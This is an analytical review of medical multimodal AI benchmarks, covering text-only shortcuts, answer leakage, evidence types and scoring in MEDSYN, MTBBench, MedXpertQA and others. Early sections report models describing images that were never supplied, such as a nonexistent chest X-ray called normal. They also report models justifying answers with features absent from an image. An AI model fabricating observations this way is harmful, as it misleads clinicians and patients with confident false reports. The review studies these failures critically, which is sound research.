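GPT-4o's refusals were unusual. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them without images to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models responded more than 60% of the time as if they could see an image, which the paper calls a mirage. When the prompt also instructed models to base statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, the mirage rate was 90% to 100% for most of them.

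The invented details can be very specific. GPT-5 wrote a report describing a nonexistent chest X-ray as normal. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke on the left side of the brain when asked about an MRI scan. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported disease much more often than a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, which may partly explain these answers. The result is still worrying for a hospital system in which an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

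The 60% figure depends on a fairly loose definition of a mirage. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so a confident but general answer could count even if it described no image. The models also reported missing images more often in their ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces Asadi and colleagues used in their tests.

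A model's explanation is weak evidence that it used the image, because the model can choose an answer from the text and then describe a picture that would support it. In the 2025 stress tests, reviewers who read the models' reasoning found correct answers justified with features absent from the image.

### How much do the images add?

Asadi and colleagues ran four models with and without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA and the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA). Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. According to the paper, every model on every benchmark got more of its accuracy from the text alone than from adding the images.

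This comparison ignores chance. The VQA-RAD questions in the experiment were all yes/no, so images can add at most 50 points to what a coin flip would score. Any model that guesses at least as well as a coin flip will therefore produce the reported result on VQA-RAD, however well it reads X-rays.

MedXpertQA questions have five options, so chance is 20%. Asadi and colleagues report how many of its 2,000 image questions three models answered correctly without the images, which allows a fairer comparison.

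| Model | Text only (%) | With images (%) | Gain from images (points) | Text-only score above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 17.9 |

After subtracting the score expected from chance, the text and images contribute about equally for GPT-5.1, while the images contribute more than twice as much as the text for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's gain from images is larger than its text-only score, which contradicts the paper's statement about every model and benchmark. The same is true on MicroVQA, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them. These counts may come from a separate run. Either way, the images clearly matter to the strongest of the three models, and a good part of the text's contribution is legitimate because MedXpertQA's questions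 include information about the patient.

Text-only scores also depend on what the researchers tell the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, on all three benchmarks where they tried this. They infer that a model that answers as if it has an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. That is possible, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the prompt that announced the missing image also asked for a written reason, so the announcement wasn't the only difference between the two runs. Whatever the mechanism, a control that announces the missing image will probably undercount the questions that a model can answer without it.

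### The model that beat radiologists without seeing an X-ray

One experiment in *Mirage* used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. They then tested it on the benchmark's private test questions. It beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, and the average radiologist by more than 10%.

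The small model had learned what right answers in ReXVQA tend to look like, so its score isn't evidence that it knows more about chest X-rays than radiologists do. The frontier models and the radiologists had no comparable training on the benchmark's questions, so they faced a harder task. The experiment shows that the benchmark contains patterns strong enough to put a model at the top of the ranking without reading any images. It doesn't show that frontier models use the same patterns.

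Asadi and colleagues blame hidden regularities in how the questions were written, including patterns typical of the language models that often write them. Suppose a language model usually words the correct option in the style of the original X-ray report but invents the wrong options. A person might never notice the difference in style, but 100,000 examples are more than enough for a model to learn it.

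### Knowledge, patterns or memory?

A model that answers correctly without the image may be applying medical knowledge to the text. If the question describes a long-term smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, lung cancer is a sensible answer even without a scan. This is the only one of the possible explanations that involves clinical reasoning. Researchers can test for it by deleting the description of the patient and keeping the question and options. If text-only accuracy drops sharply, the model was relying on the description. The NEJM examples that consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" already lack a description, so a patient's history contributes little to a model's success on them, though knowing which diseases are common might still help a bit.

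A model that answers correctly without the image may be exploiting statistical patterns in the questions and options, known as shortcuts, rather than recalling memorized answers. Replacing the distractors tests for one kind of pattern. Asadi and colleagues used a method that detects many more: they trained a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and tested it on others. Memorization is unlikely to explain their result, because the test questions were private and Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

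A model may also answer without the image because it has memorised the question. The best test for this is to compare its accuracy on older and newer questions from the same series, since it can't have memorised a question that first appeared after its training data ended. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* did this with exam dates and found no evidence of substantial direct exposure. However, a new question may paraphrase an old one, companies often don't disclose their training data, and the newer exam may just be harder. The risk is real for public questions, as spot checks in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* found some items online word for word or nearly so.

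Some results fit more than one explanation. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name. The name might help the model recall particular questions, or it might only indicate what sort of answer is usually correct on that benchmark. GPT-5's 37.7% on the hand-picked NEJM questions is also ambiguous. The model had almost no patient information, so medical knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the score, but the distractor test can't show whether the model relied on patterns or memory. Splitting those 175 questions by publication date would be an easy next step.

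### What happens if the bad questions are removed

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from text alone, as some makers of case-based benchmarks do. Asadi and colleagues propose a strict version called B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models under comparison answers it correctly without the image. With three models, this left 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 questions and 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042.

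Much of that loss comes from lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure would discard about half of even a flawless benchmark. It would also remove some good questions in which the history suggests the diagnosis and the image confirms it.

The cleaning leaves a skewed set of questions, including those where the text points to the wrong answer and any with a mistake in the answer key, since a model will rarely match a wrong key with or without the image. This may be why the scores fell so far. On MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro went from 77.8% to 52.3% and GPT-5.1 from 65.5% to 41.1%. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 went from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance and doesn't measure its true ability with microscope images. Asadi and colleagues say the scores are useful only for comparing the models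 that took part in the cleaning. Even in that comparison, a model's own lucky guesses affect which questions remain.

### Can questions with mixed evidence have the same flaws?

Shortcuts and memorised questions are a separate problem from the lack of mixed evidence in single-image benchmarks. Removing the shortcuts from VQA-RAD would make it a better test of image reading, but it still wouldn't test whether a model can weigh a scan against a blood result.

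Even when a question supplies a history, a CT scan, blood results and a biopsy, a model may pick the right diagnosis because of the other options on the list. Longer cases may be more prone to such shortcuts, since their text has more room for clues and the published reports they come from may be in the model's training data.

A text-only control is also less informative for such a question. Removing the images from the invented lung-nodule case would take away the CT scan and the microscope slide but leave the positive PR3-ANCA blood test, which is nearly enough for the diagnosis. A model that still answered correctly could have reasoned soundly from the blood test or picked up a clue in the options, and its score would be the same either way.

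## Do newer benchmarks combine different kinds of evidence, or only more images?

A benchmark can go beyond a single image by showing more images with each question or by adding other types of evidence. Papers about new benchmarks often don't distinguish between the two. Showing more images makes it possible to test whether a model can follow a blood vessel through twelve slices of one CT scan. But a model that does this perfectly could still draw the wrong conclusion when the CT scan suggests cancer and the biopsy doesn't.

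Apart from case-based benchmarks such as MEDSYN and MedReaMM, most newer benchmarks add more images or pair an image with the patient's history. Few of their questions require a model to combine findings from a single patient's scan, blood test and microscope slide.

### More images

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the 2,851 multiple-choice questions in *MedFrameQA* from medical teaching videos on YouTube. They searched for 114 combinations of imaging type and disease, such as "brain tumor MRI", and used software to extract the frames where the picture changed. GPT-4o discarded frames that were unclear or not mainly medical. A speech-recognition program transcribed the narration, and GPT-4o turned the transcript into a caption for each frame. When neighbouring captions were about the same clinical topic, GPT-4o combined their frames into a group of two to five and wrote a question from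 their captions. The researchers told it to refer to the images by position and to write questions that required information from across the sequence. The questions use 9,237 frames, an average of 3.24 each.

In one question, an ultrasound image shows a blood vessel pattern that suggests a parathyroid adenoma, a benign tumour of a small gland in the neck. Two others show where the lump lies relative to the thyroid. OpenAI's o1 recognised the vessel pattern but ignored the position and chose the wrong answer. The question needs several images, but they are all ultrasound.

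Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 11 models, at 54.8%, and GPT-4o scored 45.7%. GPT-4o scored 69.9% on VQA-RAD, and Yu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models struggle to understand several images together. The comparison is weak because about half of VQA-RAD's answers are "yes" or "no", and because the team removed from their own benchmark every question that GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4 Turbo all answered correctly. Their breakdown by number of frames, in percent correct, is more informative.

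| Model | 2 frames | 3 frames | 4 frames | 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 45.2 | 40.2 | 45.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43.7 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |

Scores mostly don't fall as the number of frames rises, as they should if combining images were the main difficulty. Neighbouring frames of a video may show much the same thing, so a model might need only one or two of the five. The comparison is imperfect because each column has different questions. Asking the same questions with a single frame would be a better test.

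*Beyond Single View* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with a much better example of combining evidence. A 55-year-old woman may have mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. CT shows thickened skin over an enlarged breast, MRI shows an abnormal signal in the spine, and a tissue sample is malignant. Together these suggest breast cancer that has spread to the spine. MedMultiBench, the benchmark the paper introduces, rarely tests anything like this. Its 11,392 questions come from eight existing collections, including OmniMedVQA and MedFrameQA.

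| Task | Questions | What the model puts together |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an organ | 1,019 | Views in different planes |
| Detecting a disease | 703 | Complementary kinds of image |
| Reading a mask | 978 | An image and an outline of one region in it |
| Describing several images | 992 | Front and side X-rays, or a CT scan and an X-ray |
| Choosing or matching an image | 1,824 | Four candidate images |
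| Describing a difference | 1,022 | Two images with different diagnoses or appearances |
| Judging change over time | 702 | Scans from different dates |
| Reordering | 426 | Four pieces of one image |
| Counting | 681 | Several images, some showing a given disease |
| Understanding video frames | 1,000 | Questions from MedFrameQA |
| Learning from examples | 2,045 | Worked examples and a new question |

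All of these tasks involve several images, but many have little to do with diagnosing a patient. The reordering task is a four-piece jigsaw puzzle. In the counting task, the model counts how many images in a set show a finding such as abnormal blood vessels at the back of the eye. Only two tasks, disease detection and the description of several images, explicitly involve different kinds of scan. They account for 1,695 questions, 15% of the total, and many of these will involve only two X-ray views. No task involves laboratory results or genetic data.

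Some questions also describe the images in words. One from the video task asks for the most likely explanation of an enlarged, elongated right ovary, given no dominant follicles and a thin womb lining. The model is supposed to get these findings from two ultrasound images, but it could answer from the wording alone.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that open-source models got worse as the number of images grew, while closed models handled the increase better. They attributed this to information overload. In MedFrameQA, however, MedGemma, an open model, did slightly better with five frames than with two. The tasks differ a lot, so the findings could both be right. Neither finding shows how well models reconcile different types of evidence.

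### A history around the image

For MedXpertQA MM, the multimodal half of *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 10,868 questions from licensing, specialist and radiology exams and from the NEJM Image Challenge. They removed questions that human candidates found easy and those that any of three small models answered correctly in all four attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the rest so that models would be less likely to recognise them, and doctors checked the results. This left 2,000 test questions.

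Many of these questions include a history. One describes a 30-year-old man with worsening fatigue and breathlessness who travelled to South America a year ago, shows a biopsy of his heart, and asks whether the cause is autoimmune, viral, bacterial, fungal or parasitic. His trip hints at Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, and a biopsy can show the parasite. The question has only one image but combines two types of evidence, the history and the biopsy.

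Another question has three images but only one type of visual evidence, because all three are X-rays. They show a 64-year-old man's injured shoulder before and after doctors put the joint back in place. Ten days later he can't lift his arm to the side, and the question asks which test to order. A model chose a nerve test, but the correct answer is an MRI of the shoulder because a torn tendon is more likely at his age.

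In tests by Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 42.8% and o1 scored 56.3% on a tenth of the questions, compared with 45.5% for students and trainees preparing for their exams. The human score is low partly because the team had removed questions that people found easy. Newer models scored much higher in the *Mirage* experiments.

*Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "multi-source integration", whose name suggests that it tests whether models can combine different kinds of evidence. The team took images and captions from published case reports and research articles. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote question templates, and GPT-5 mini chose a template for each image and took the correct answer from the caption. Three models generated wrong options, from which people selected four. The team then removed questions that three small models all answered correctly,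 and licensed physicians reviewed the rest.

The benchmark has 20,653 questions and 20,653 images, so each question comes with one image. The "sources" in the category's name are several abnormalities in the same case, and the model has to pick out the ones that matter for the diagnosis. An X-ray showing both a mass and fluid around the lung would fit. Some journal figures have several panels, so a few questions may include more than one kind of scan, but the category doesn't require it.

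GPT-5 scored 69.0% in this category and 57.8% overall. It scored higher in only one of the other six categories, telling apart findings that look alike, and lowest on rare conditions, at 55.2%. The 69% does not show that GPT-5 combines medical evidence well.

Gong and colleagues also asked 3,998 open-ended questions, on which GPT-5 scored 48.7 out of 100. Almost 19 of those points were for consistent and coherent answers. It scored only 40.5 out of 100 for describing the image accurately and only 34.7 out of 100 for reaching the correct answer.

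### Why the comparison tables disagree

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Every VQA-RAD question comes with exactly one image, but the number of images per question listed for it in these tables ranges from 0.09 to 1. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes one of these tables and introduces MedThinkVQA, a benchmark made from radiology teaching cases.

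| Benchmark | Figure | Who gives it | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 0.09 | Yu and colleagues | 315 images ÷ 3,515 questions in the whole dataset |
| VQA-RAD | 0.45 | Zuo and colleagues, Yao and colleagues | 204 images ÷ 451 test questions |
| VQA-RAD | 1 | Chen and colleagues | Images shown with each question |
| MedXpertQA MM | 1.43 | Zuo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues | 2,852 images ÷ 2,000 questions |
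| MedXpertQA MM | 2.1 | Chen and colleagues | Labelled as images per case, probably for only some of the questions |

Dividing the number of images by the number of questions measures how often a benchmark reuses its images. If ten questions are about the same X-ray, the ratio is 0.1, even though the model sees a whole X-ray every time. Zuo and colleagues accurately call their figure an image-to-question ratio. Yao and colleagues list the same 0.45 under "images per case", where it makes no sense. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as the average number of images per question. They also use the whole dataset for VQA-RAD but much smaller counts for PathVQA and SLAKE, so their rows aren't comparable.

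For MedXpertQA MM, 1.43 is the average number of images per question only if no two questions share an image. At the 2.1 average, 2,000 questions would show 4,200 images, but the same table lists about 2,800. Either many questions share images or the average leaves out most of the single-image questions.

The next column of that table makes the second explanation more likely. It lists 2.74 evidence types per case for MedXpertQA MM and 3.97 for MEDSYN. The MEDSYN figure is an average over the whole benchmark, but Chen and colleagues explain in their text that the MedXpertQA MM figure covers only a small subset of questions with several evidence types. The average over all of MedXpertQA MM must therefore be lower than 2.74, so the gap between the two benchmarks is larger than the difference in the table.

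The averages of 2.74 evidence types and 2.1 images per question are also hard to reconcile. If only visual evidence counts, a question can't have more evidence types than images unless one image contains several types. The two averages may cover different sets of questions, or the 2.74 may include written evidence such as the patient's history.

MEDSYN's figure of 3.97 types per case seems to count only visual types, since Chen and colleagues support it with a chart of those. Their image counts also differ slightly. An average of 8.42 images over 452 cases comes to about 3,800, but the table lists 3,600. This discrepancy doesn't change the comparison much.

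Published descriptions of MedXpertQA differ on whether it combines images. Xu and colleagues list it among benchmarks restricted to a single image, which is wrong, as the shoulder question shows. Yao and colleagues mark it as having no questions that require two kinds of medical imaging, while Chen and colleagues report that a few of its questions have several types of evidence. Yao's and Chen's descriptions are compatible if the evidence types include non-imaging material such as laboratory tables.

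### A simulated tumour board

Even a correct count of evidence types wouldn't show how many questions require a model to combine them. A likely source of such questions is the molecular tumour board, a meeting where oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and other specialists discuss a cancer patient and recommend a treatment based on the patient's history, the tumour tissue and its genetic changes. *MTBBench* (2025) imitates these meetings with 573 questions about 66 patients, divided into two tracks.

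The image track covers 26 patients with head and neck cancer. Each has about 40 files, including slides with the standard pink and purple stain (H&E), about 26 images with stains that mark particular proteins, and a blood test report. GPT-4o wrote 15 questions for each patient, and experts checked some of them. The model being tested gets a list of files and has to request the ones to open, and the files close again after each question. The slides are available first, then the blood tests from before surgery, then the surgeon's report.

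The other track follows 40 patients over time. Each patient has about five files, including a pathology report, tables of genetic changes in the tumour, and a timeline of scans, treatments and test results. Its 183 questions, written by hand with feedback from clinicians, ask whether the patient will survive, whether the cancer will come back and whether it will progress.

The image track has no genetic data and the other track has no images, so a model never has to weigh slide images against genetic data. That is a large omission for a simulated tumour board, though the written pathology reports partly make up for it.

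Many of the questions in the image track also need only one type of evidence. Of the 15 questions per patient, nine are about microscope images and four are about blood tests. Three of the microscopy questions require two kinds of stain, but both show the same tissue. Only the last two questions for each patient, on survival after five years and recurrence within two, require the slides, blood tests and surgical findings together, for a total of 52 questions out of 390.

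The table shows the percentage of questions in the image track that some of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Microscopy | Blood tests | Survival and recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 62.0 | 79.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.2 | 76.9 | 59.9 |
| o4-mini | 59.5 | 77.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 90B | 54.6 | 82.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 61.1 | 53.9 |

These models are now several generations old. Only the last column bears on combining evidence, and it is the least reliable, with a margin of error of 11 to 15 points either way. Blind guessing would score about 50%, but a better baseline is to always predict the more common outcome. If two thirds of the patients survived and two thirds had no recurrence, that baseline would score 67%, higher than any model in the table.

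In the track that follows patients over time, Qwen3-32B scored 83.0% on survival. Llama 3.3 70B had the best scores on progression (68.2%) and recurrence (56.7%). *MTBBench* treats the low scores as a sign that models reason poorly over time. Part of the shortfall must have another cause, because doctors can't predict every recurrence either. Ten experts reviewed a set of 45 questions and largely agreed on their quality, but that doesn't mean the answers can be predicted.

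One example is a 61-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer. A tumour marker in her blood had fallen from 121 to 52, and her latest scan showed no progression. Qwen3-32B reopened her files and correctly predicted that the cancer wouldn't progress within a year. Gemma 3 27B predicted that it would, and its answer cited the still-raised marker, an unclear earlier scan and how often this kind of cancer returns. The benchmark gives no credit for these arguments, although they are reasonable.

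Models that opened more files generally scored higher, and *MTBBench* infers that gathering information matters more than model size. But more capable models may also open more files, so the correlation doesn't prove this. The correlation also disappears for the survival and recurrence questions in the image track, where combining files should help most.

Specialised tools helped more clearly. One matched slides to written descriptions, another estimated the share of stained cells, and two more looked up research articles and drugs. They raised scores on individual tasks by up to 9.0% in the image track and 11.2% in the other track. The microscopy gains suggest that part of the models' difficulty was reading the slides.

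### What form does the evidence take?

Two benchmarks can both include blood tests or microscopy and still test different skills, depending on how they present them.

| Benchmark | Laboratory results | Microscopy | Omics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA | No category | No separate category | No |
| MedXpertQA MM | Text or pictures of tables | Pictures in exam questions | No category |
| Med-CMR | No category | Journal figures | No category |
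| MedMultiBench | No task | Images from older datasets | No task |
| MEDSYN | Cropped pictures of tables | Cropped journal figures | Named, but no separate results |
| MTBBench, images | A file with normal ranges | Shrunken slides and close-ups | No |
| MTBBench, over time | Entries in a timeline | Written report | Tables of genetic changes |

MEDSYN's laboratory results are pictures of tables cropped from journal pages. A model has to read the numbers before it can interpret them, so a wrong diagnosis may come from a misread decimal point. MEDSYN also has a version in which written findings replace the pictures. MTBBench supplies blood results as data, along with a table of normal ranges. Some of its questions, such as whether a patient's kidneys are impaired, may need little more than comparing a value with its range. That would help explain why every model in its image track did better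 on blood tests than on microscopy.

Pathologists usually scan a whole slide at low magnification and then zoom in on suspicious areas. In a journal figure, somebody has already chosen the area and the magnification. MTBBench includes whole slides, but at reduced size, because general multimodal models can't process the full-resolution files. It also offers close-ups of regions that experts have marked. In one example, GPT-4o opened both the slide and the close-up and identified the tumour type, while Qwen2.5-7B opened only the reduced slide and got it wrong. A model that opens the right close-up doesn't have to search the slide for the important area, though that search is a substantial part of a pathologist's job.

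Omics is the rarest evidence type. Chen and colleagues mention in their introduction that clinicians use it, but it isn't among the categories they had GPT-5 extract from each case. They report separate results for laboratory tests, CT, microscopy, MRI, clinical photographs and X-rays. Some of the published cases probably include a genetic test, perhaps within a laboratory table or the written history, but MEDSYN's scores don't measure how well models use omics evidence.

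MTBBench is the only one of these benchmarks that treats omics as a separate evidence type. Its comparison table lists two related projects, HEST-1k and BixBench. HEST-1k pairs tissue images with measurements of gene activity across the tissue, but *MTBBench* notes that the dataset lacks the reasoning needed for clinical decisions. BixBench tests AI agents on computational biology, not patient care.

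The genetic data in MTBBench also list changes that a laboratory has already identified, rather than raw sequencing results. *CoMMa* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a system of cooperating AI agents, prints the data for a patient with colon cancer. They include "TP53 p.C242F", a change to one amino acid in a protein that normally suppresses tumours, and extra copies of the gene ERBB2. The model has to interpret what these changes mean for the patient but doesn't have to detect them, much as if it were given a radiologist's report instead of a scan.

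## How is a published case turned into a multi-evidence question?

Medical journals and teaching websites publish thousands of cases that include a patient's history, test results, images and an established diagnosis. Benchmark makers can therefore get several types of evidence and an answer key without recruiting patients. But doctors write case reports for readers who will be told the diagnosis, so benchmark makers have to decide where to cut off the report, which details give too much away and what counts as a correct answer.

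Three benchmarks from 2026 handle these decisions differently.

| | MEDSYN | MedReaMM | MedThinkVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 452 | 625 | 720 |
| Source | Two general medical journals | Leading journals and case websites | Eurorad, a radiology teaching site |
| Images per case | 8.42 | 2.79 | 8.12 |
| Laboratory results | Pictures of tables | Text | Only if the history mentions them |
| Answer | A ranked list, then one of four options | A ranked list of ten | One of five options |
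| Source of wrong options | GPT-5's differential | No options | Experts' differential |

MedThinkVQA also has 7,347 training cases, which bring its total to 8,067 and its average down to 6.62 images per case.

### One case, step by step

MEDSYN, which Chen and colleagues published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, contains 398 cases in English and 54 in Chinese. The English cases come from the *NEJM* series Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, and the Chinese cases come from the *National Medical Journal of China*. All were published between November 2015 and October 2025.

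One of the English cases is a six-month-old boy with abdominal pain and heavy bleeding from the bowel. Hoppen (2017) summarised the same case for German paediatricians in *Säugling mit Bauchschmerzen, Hämatochezie und Meläna*. In a Case Record, doctors first present the patient, then a specialist discusses the differential diagnosis, and the reader learns the answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues kept the material up to the differential, with the tables and figures it refers to, and used the final diagnosis as the answer key.

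They then cropped the images by hand and labelled each with its evidence type. GPT-5 copied word for word what the hospital's experts had written about each type and condensed it into one summary per type. These summaries are the expert-written findings. GPT-5 also condensed the history, with instructions to remove test results and any diagnosis named in the background. The boy's history therefore mentions an ultrasound but not its result. The team checked the results against the original reports, and clinicians checked a random fifth of them.

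A model gets each type of evidence either as pictures or as written findings, never both. Comparing the two versions helps show whether a wrong diagnosis came from misreading an image or from poor reasoning. However, the written findings can include an expert's interpretation, which GPT-5 was allowed to keep if the source stated one, so a summary of a biopsy may come close to naming the disease.

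The boy's question offers four diagnoses:

- Ileocolic intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next
- Small intestinal duplication cyst with ectopic gastric mucosa, an extra pouch of bowel containing stomach lining
- Bleeding Meckel diverticulum, a small pouch left over from development in the womb
- Acute infectious colitis, an infection of the large bowel

The history makes intussusception more likely, because pain that comes and goes, followed by a stool like redcurrant jelly, is its classic presentation. According to MSD Manuals' *Meckel Diverticulum*, a Meckel diverticulum can produce the same kind of stool, but the bleeding is usually painless in children under five.

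The blood results, however, suggest that the boy had been losing blood for longer than his two days of pain. His haemoglobin is 5.7 grams per decilitre, about half the lower limit of normal. His iron is low, and his proportion of newly made red cells is three times the upper limit. Longer blood loss would fit an ulcer that bleeds on and off. Both the duplication cyst and the Meckel diverticulum can cause such ulcers because they can contain stomach lining, which makes acid.

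The two diagnoses are hard to tell apart. Hoppen reports that the boy's doctors used a technetium scan. *Radionuclide Small Intestine Imaging* explains that this scan locates stomach lining outside the stomach. A positive scan would fit both diagnoses, so a doctor would also want to know the shape of the abnormality. The question therefore looks like a real test of combining evidence, whichever option is correct.

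The multiple-choice format still makes some of the evidence redundant. The laboratory table includes clotting tests, and their results don't suggest a clotting disorder. In an emergency department, those results would help rule out an inherited bleeding disorder such as haemophilia. None of the four options is a bleeding disorder, so a model can ignore the results.

MEDSYN cases have up to seven evidence types. The average of 3.97 per case may be slightly inflated, because GPT-5 was instructed to split combined PET-CT scans into PET and CT where feasible.

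### Enough evidence, or more than enough?

The image can't support the answer to some single-image questions, such as the VQA-Med question in which a model has to identify a lung opacity as metastatic melanoma. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by having clinicians check every case. They excluded a case if any image was unreadable or the evidence as a whole wasn't enough to confirm the diagnosis.

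MEDSYN doesn't report how many cases failed its checks, but probably very few did. The *NEJM* prints about 40 Case Records a year, so ten years would supply about 400, and MEDSYN has 398.

MedReaMM's reviewers were much stricter, although some of their cases came from the same journal. Wei and colleagues started with 2,359 reports from journals with an impact factor above 40 (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) and 508 from case websites. They dropped reports that had no images or dealt only with the cause of a disease, which left 1,527, and then screened for leaked answers, which left 1,193. Two senior physicians compared each remaining case with the original report and rejected it if either thought the material was inaccurate or didn't support the diagnosis. They rejected almost half of the cases, leaving 625.

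In both projects, the reviewers knew the diagnosis when they judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and clues look clearer in hindsight. In two other tasks, senior physicians were given the MEDSYN cases without being told the diagnosis, and they chose the right one from four options in 72% of the English cases.

As with the single-image benchmarks, asking for another test is never the right response, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete information is common in practice.

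A case whose biopsy alone settles the diagnosis also passes both teams' checks, even though a model doesn't need to combine evidence to answer it. For MedThinkVQA, two clinicians reviewed the 778 images in 96 test cases and judged that 88% of the images supported the final diagnosis. But an image can support a diagnosis without being necessary for it, as when five slices show the same tumour.

Some cases seem to need more than one type of evidence. Yao and colleagues describe a 61-year-old woman with pelvic pain and a tumour between the rectum and the vagina. Her nine images come from endoscopy, CT, MRI and microscopy. The microscope slide points to a gynaecological cancer, which counts against a tumour of the rectum. MRI shows a normal right ovary and an intact inner layer of the cervix, which counts against a tumour that started in either. A model that used only the slide or only the MRI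 would have trouble ruling out all the alternatives.

### What counts as giving away the answer

MedReaMM's cases average 833 words, and any of those words could name the disease.

Wei and colleagues first had GPT-5 strip the image captions down to basic facts, such as the scan type, body part and slide stain. Three medical students then compared each case with the original report and looked for three kinds of label leakage: a mention of the main diagnosis in the text, a caption that still interpreted the image, and an image taken after the diagnosis, such as one showing recovery. When at least two students found a leak, the team removed the case if the leak was in the text, and removed or cropped the image if the leak was there.

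The students' agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed often enough that some leaks probably remain, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that subtle clues may have survived.

MedThinkVQA's screening covers only the clinical history. Yao and colleagues removed 137 cases whose history contained the diagnosis, a synonym or abbreviation of it, or a tentative mention such as "rule out X". This prevents a model from copying the referring doctor's suspicion. But if the screening works perfectly, any disease suspected in a remaining history must be wrong, so a model could eliminate that option without looking at the images. The remaining cases also under-represent patients whose doctors suspected the right disease from the start, even though such a suspicion is a common reason to order a scan.

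MEDSYN's rule against naming diagnoses could have a similar drawback. One of its Chinese source reports describes a 34-year-old woman with bloody diarrhoea. Another hospital had diagnosed ulcerative colitis and treated her for it, but she turned out to have solitary rectal ulcer syndrome. If GPT-5 followed the rule, it removed the earlier diagnosis from her history, so the model being tested doesn't have to question it as a doctor would have. GPT-5 may not have applied the rule so literally, since the bleeding boy's history still mentions colic and reflux.

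The teams also disagree about follow-up images. About 30% of MedThinkVQA's test cases include scans from different dates, so the benchmark can test whether a model understands change over time, which VQA-RAD can't. One case follows a nine-year-old boy whose tuberculosis caused lung cysts. His last CT scans, from eight months after he left hospital, show almost clear lungs. Yao and colleagues count this recovery as evidence that a model should use to rule out other cystic lung diseases, but under MedReaMM's rules it would be a leak. MedReaMM's rule is closer to the task doctors face, because the boy's doctors needed a diagnosis long before they could see how he recovered.

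Screening a case doesn't help if the original report was in the model's training data. Wei and colleagues compared scores by year of publication and found no notable drop for cases from 2025, which they assumed were too recent to have been included. Yao and colleagues measured how closely models' answers matched the wording of the questions and found 20% to 24% similarity, well below the 50% that usually signals a high risk. Their method could detect memorized wording but would miss a model that had memorized only the diagnosis.

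### Writing an answer or choosing one

MedReaMM gives no answer options, which helped GPT-5 on the *NEJM* quiz questions even without the images. A model must instead list ten diseases in order of likelihood. These lists are harder to mark because doctors have many names for the same disease.

Wei and colleagues mark each list in two ways. The first converts every diagnosis to a code from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and requires the codes to match exactly. The second uses a language model trained on medical terms to turn each name into a list of numbers, and counts two names as a match if their similarity is at least 0.85. Both methods should accept some differences in wording that VQA-Med's word-for-word marking would reject.

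The choice between code matching and similarity matching makes a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's list included the main diagnosis in 68.0% of cases by code but 56.5% by similarity. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly ahead of GPT-4o by code (56.5% against 55.7%) but far behind by similarity (39.8% against 48.2%). Code matching may count too many answers as correct, since one code can cover several related conditions and the software accepts partial matches when it can't find a full one. Similarity matching may miss synonyms. Having doctors mark a sample of the lists would show which method is more accurate.

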